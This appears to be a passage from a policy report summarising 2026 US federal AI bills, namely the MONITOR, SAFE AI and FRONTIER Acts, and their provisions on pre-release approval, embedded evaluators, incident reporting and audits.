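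- Senator Adam Schiff's **MONITOR Act** would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised **FRONTIER Act** would set no binding federal safety standards.

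Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would set uniform national standards for incident reporting, independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by the size of the developer. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, said it would require "timely reporting of serious safety incidents". How much the bill would add to state law depends on the definition of a serious incident. A federal duty with California's threshold would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach either.

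The SAFE AI Act could also reveal incidents through evaluators working inside a company, who might notice events it had not reported.

In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. One of them would require incident reports and outside audits. By December 4, none of the three main bills had become law.
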